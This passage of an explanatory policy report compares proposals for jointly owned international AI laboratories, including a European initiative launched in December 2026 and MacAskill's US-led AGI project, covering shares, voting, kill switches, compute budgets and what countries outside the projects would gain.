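On 2 December 2026, the Élysée, the French president's office, announced the European Future AI Initiative, a joint laboratory with government support, in the press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Its founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. It will be a non-profit that practises open science, and should begin work between April and June 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

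The initiative starts with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million of this over five years. The member countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year:

100,000,000 hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 11,400 chips running without a break

If these are as fast as H100s and run at 40% of their maximum speed, they could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples could do the same in six weeks. The initiative would therefore have plenty of computing power for serious research but too little to compete with the leading companies on scale. The founders seem to accept this, since they want to pursue research that is too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities. No founding country is in the Global South, so the initiative falls short of what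 Bello asked for on ownership.

### An international project led by the United States

The most detailed plan for co-ownership includes the United States. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes an organisation that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He bases the plan on Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites.

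The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making chips. Members would agree to train frontier models only through the project or with its permission. The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be.

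| Who | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Other countries and companies that buy in | 23% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |

Investors would receive profits and votes in proportion to their shares, except that companies couldn't vote. The United States could settle most questions alone, but major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and what principles to train into it.

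MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out that second condition. If companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale and their shares didn't count in votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 78 points, exactly two thirds, which would be enough to make even the major decisions alone.

Technical measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of each founding country could shut down the project's data centres with a kill switch. The weights would be encrypted, and unlocking them would take at least six of the nine founders. One way to do this, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the key on a curve that any six points determine. Each founder holds one point, and five founders who combine their points learn nothing about the key. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run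 the model, so this protects a stored copy much better than one in use.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another version of the same note, says the United States plausibly wouldn't accept the kill switches. It offers a milder alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own chips.

The United States might join to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Other countries could also pressure it, for example by threatening to withhold the Dutch machines that print chips. MacAskill expects such threats to be more plausible if leaders believe AI will soon improve itself very quickly. Otherwise, the Netherlands would risk its relations with its most powerful ally for a small minority share.

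He is unsure whether the project should exist. He worries about bureaucracy, concentrated power and how unusual such an arrangement would be. He has become more hesitant since first writing the note, because he now thinks it more likely that AI's self-improvement will be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI safe. He still tentatively favours the project, and thinks a worked-out plan would be useful if a crisis suddenly made governments want one.

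### What countries outside would get

Under MacAskill's plan, a country would stay in good standing if it didn't attack members or train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. It could then buy access to the models the project opens up, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

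Half of the 10% reserved for countries in good standing would be divided equally between them, and the other half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, Kenya, with about 57 million people, would get:

5% ÷ 193 + 5% × (57 million ÷ 8.2 billion) ≈ 0.06%

If the project made a profit of $100 billion in a year, Kenya would receive about $60 million, or roughly a dollar per person. The profit would have to be very large to change many lives. Kenya can currently buy H100s or better chips without an American licence, but it could lose that access, because the draft treaty lists the right to buy them as a benefit of membership.

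| Plan | Status | Who takes part | What other countries get | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Proposal | Bridge powers that choose to join | Possibly a research partnership, or models if the founders share them | Up to the founders |
| "CERN for AI" before New Delhi | Proposal | A group of governments | Bello wants part-ownership for the Global South | Not settled |
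| European Future AI Initiative | Launched in December 2026 | Seven European countries, the Commission and companies | Published research | Research shared as open science |
| MacAskill's AGI project | Proposal | Nine founders, and others that buy in | Access to some models, trade and part of the profits | Models the project chooses to open |

### The case against joining in

Adding a competitor usually raises the danger in the race models described earlier. A laboratory with the European initiative's budget is unlikely to make OpenAI cut corners on safety, but a successful partnership might. Abecassis and colleagues argue that their proposed partnership would answer to governments instead of shareholders and could use its commitment to safety to attract researchers. Their argument might hold if the partnership's members were content to stay slightly behind. But the Blueprint warns governments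 that falling behind would make them economically and militarily weak, and ministers who believe this may press the laboratory to hurry.

MacAskill's project would reduce the number of competitors among its members. He admits that its larger training runs would speed up AI development, but he would accept this to gain a lead big enough to pause at crucial moments. China could join as an ordinary member, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. But if China stayed out, it would face a much larger American-led project and have more reason to race.

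Joint projects can also be slow, because governments argue about money and where to put the buildings. To address this, the Blueprint would let appointed managers run the laboratory. MacAskill relies on the American majority, which makes decisions faster by giving the other members less say. A country that joins to gain influence should ask for a veto over the few decisions it cares about most, such as the release of a model.

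Leaks between members are another risk. They would do less harm to the European initiative, which plans to share its research anyway. A frontier project would prefer members with good security and a history of trusting each other, and those are mostly rich countries. MacAskill concedes that his founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but doubts that the United States would agree to anything fairer.

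The other defence of a small club is that several owners will find it harder than one to keep a technology from everyone else. If France wanted to sell a model to Senegal and Germany didn't, they would have to discuss it. The advantage for outsiders is modest, because the members might also agree to keep their lead.

Most countries could not afford to join a joint laboratory even if they were invited. A tenth of the projected 2028 cluster would cost about two thirds of the $3 billion that Guterres wants to raise for the whole developing world. The Blueprint lets members contribute data in return for rights to the models, which would give poorer countries a better chance of joining. A group of African countries, for example, could offer carefully checked data in dozens of languages, which the laboratory would otherwise have to pay someone to create.

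A country may also have better uses for its money. According to Xinhua, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models still uncertain and recommends choosing technology to fit the problem. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, suggests other ways for middle powers to have influence, such as supplying parts for chips, evaluating models independently and verifying agreements between rivals. This work depends more on specialists and trust than on an enormous computing cluster.

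### How open the projects would be

Plan A would help other countries catch up by publishing research, but joint ownership doesn't require a project to publish anything. Kenya could own its 0.06% share and still know little about the model. The Blueprint praises transparency and suggests it could attract researchers, but proposes only that members share findings with each other. MacAskill's draft treaty requires extensive testing but doesn't require the project to show non-members the results.

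The European initiative promises the most openness. But open science usually means publishing methods and results, and a government preparing for a new model also needs to know how it fails. The founders could invite evaluators from countries outside the project to test each model before release. They would have to pay for the evaluators' compute and training, but this would cost very little compared with the cluster.
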